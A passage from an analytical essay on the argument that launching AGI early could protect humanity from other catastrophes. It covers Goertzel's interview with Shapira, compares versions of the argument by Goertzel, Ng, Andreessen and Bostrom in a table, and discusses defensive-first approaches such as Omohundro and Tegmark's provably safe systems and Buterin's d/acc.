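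Shapira asked Goertzel how likely such a disaster was. Shapira reasoned that if the world had an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2100 whatever people did about AI, even a very dangerous AI might be worth trying, but if the chance was 10%, people should be more careful. Goertzel called it a fool's game to choose a number and said that a calculation would not change what he did.

However, his argument depends heavily on the chance of another catastrophe by 2100. Suppose again that an AGI launched today would be 20% likely to kill everyone, and that safety work cuts this risk by 10% a year. If the chance of another catastrophe is 80%, the best wait before launching is about one year. At 20% it is about 19 years, and at 10% it is more than 25 years.

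Shapira then asked Goertzel whether he would turn a dial that made every research breakthrough arrive in half the time. Goertzel said he would, because his own group would still finish before the big companies and the Chinese government. He also said that the greatest danger would come between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when leaders such as Trump, Xi and Putin might use early AGIs against one another. He expected the AGIs to become far more capable within six to twelve months. The dial would speed up research, including safety research, but not diplomacy, so it would help least with conflict between national leaders.

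Goertzel had also moved closer to Yudkowsky on one point. He had what he considered a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a well-designed AGI that starts out compassionate will probably remain so as it improves itself. In 2005 Yudkowsky had looked for a property that survives every rewrite, but he wanted a proof that it would survive, while Goertzel claimed only that it was likely. Goertzel had also tried and failed to show that an AGI that starts out nasty would become kind, which suggested that the starting point matters a great deal and that the time people spend getting it right does too.

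### How the premises changed

The table compares the main versions. "Survival" means humanity's survival, and "lives" means the lives of people who would die of disease or old age during a delay.

| Version | Can anyone prove AGI safe? | What AI would protect people from | Danger from AI itself | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2010 | Very doubtful | Nanotechnology, biotechnology, narrow AI, disease | Possible, but nobody has shown it is likely | Survival, lives, careful builders |
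| Goertzel, 2015 | People should not want such a proof | Mainly engineered pathogens and terrorists | "Not that high" | Survival |
| Goertzel, 2023 | Plays no part | Bioweapons, meteors, climate change, aging | No likelier than extinction without AGI | Survival, lives, the lead over China |
| Ng, 2023 | Plays no part | Pandemics, climate change, asteroids | Left out | Survival |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Plays no part | Preventable deaths | Near zero | Lives |
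| Goertzel, 2025 | Nothing can guarantee safety | Plays no part | Nobody can rule out extinction | Careful builders |
| Bostrom, 2026 | Plays no part | Disease and aging | Any level, even very high | Lives |
| Goertzel, 2026 | He can argue that compassion will probably last | Nanotechnology, bioweapons, war | Refuses to estimate | Survival, lives |

The premise that nobody can prove AGI safe has almost disappeared outside Goertzel's writing. His opponents in 2010 wanted a proof, so he had to explain why they would never get one. The best-known demand in 2023 was for a six-month pause, so its critics had no reason to discuss whether a proof was possible.

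Andreessen and Bostrom both count lives in their versions of the argument, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Andreessen can call delay murder because he sees almost no danger from AI. Bostrom allows for a high chance that AI kills everyone and still often favors an early launch, because he counts only people now alive. Neither claims that faster AI lowers the total risk of catastrophe. Ng does, but he leaves the risk from AI out of the total.

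Direct influence is easiest to trace within Goertzel's own work, among his associates at Mindplex, and from e/acc to Andreessen. Ng and Andreessen could easily have reached their versions without Goertzel, since the idea that technology protects people is much older than the 2010 dispute.

### Defenses first

People who worry about AI also compare it with other dangers, and they often conclude that protective technologies should come first. In *Provably safe systems*, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark discuss a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, releases the virus from AGI-controlled drones, and uses AGIs to spread its message on social media. Omohundro and Tegmark argue that infrastructure with proven safety properties could stop this attack. They want equipment that will not help anyone make such a virus, whereas Goertzel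 wants an AGI to protect people from engineered viruses.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with a milder program that he called d/acc. The "d" stands for "defensive", and also for "decentralized" and "democratic". Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for most technology but thinks people should be especially careful with AI. He wants to speed up technologies that make defense easier than attack, which is close to what Bostrom called differential technological development in 2002.

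Building defenses first reduces the background risk without launching an AGI, so it weakens the case for hurrying. On Ord's figures, the best wait before launching an AGI with a 20% chance of killing everyone is 31 years. If better defenses halved the background risk, the best wait would be 38 years.

Goertzel told Shapira that he was "more d/acc than e/acc", because he favors speeding up AGI only if people do it in the right way, which for him mainly means decentralized development. Shapira liked the idea of d/acc but could not see how the world would stay in balance once many groups had superhuman AI. Goertzel answered that superintelligences would find it more efficient to cooperate than to fight, and might merge into something between a society and a single mind. He was less confident about the period before that, when people would still be in charge of the AIs.
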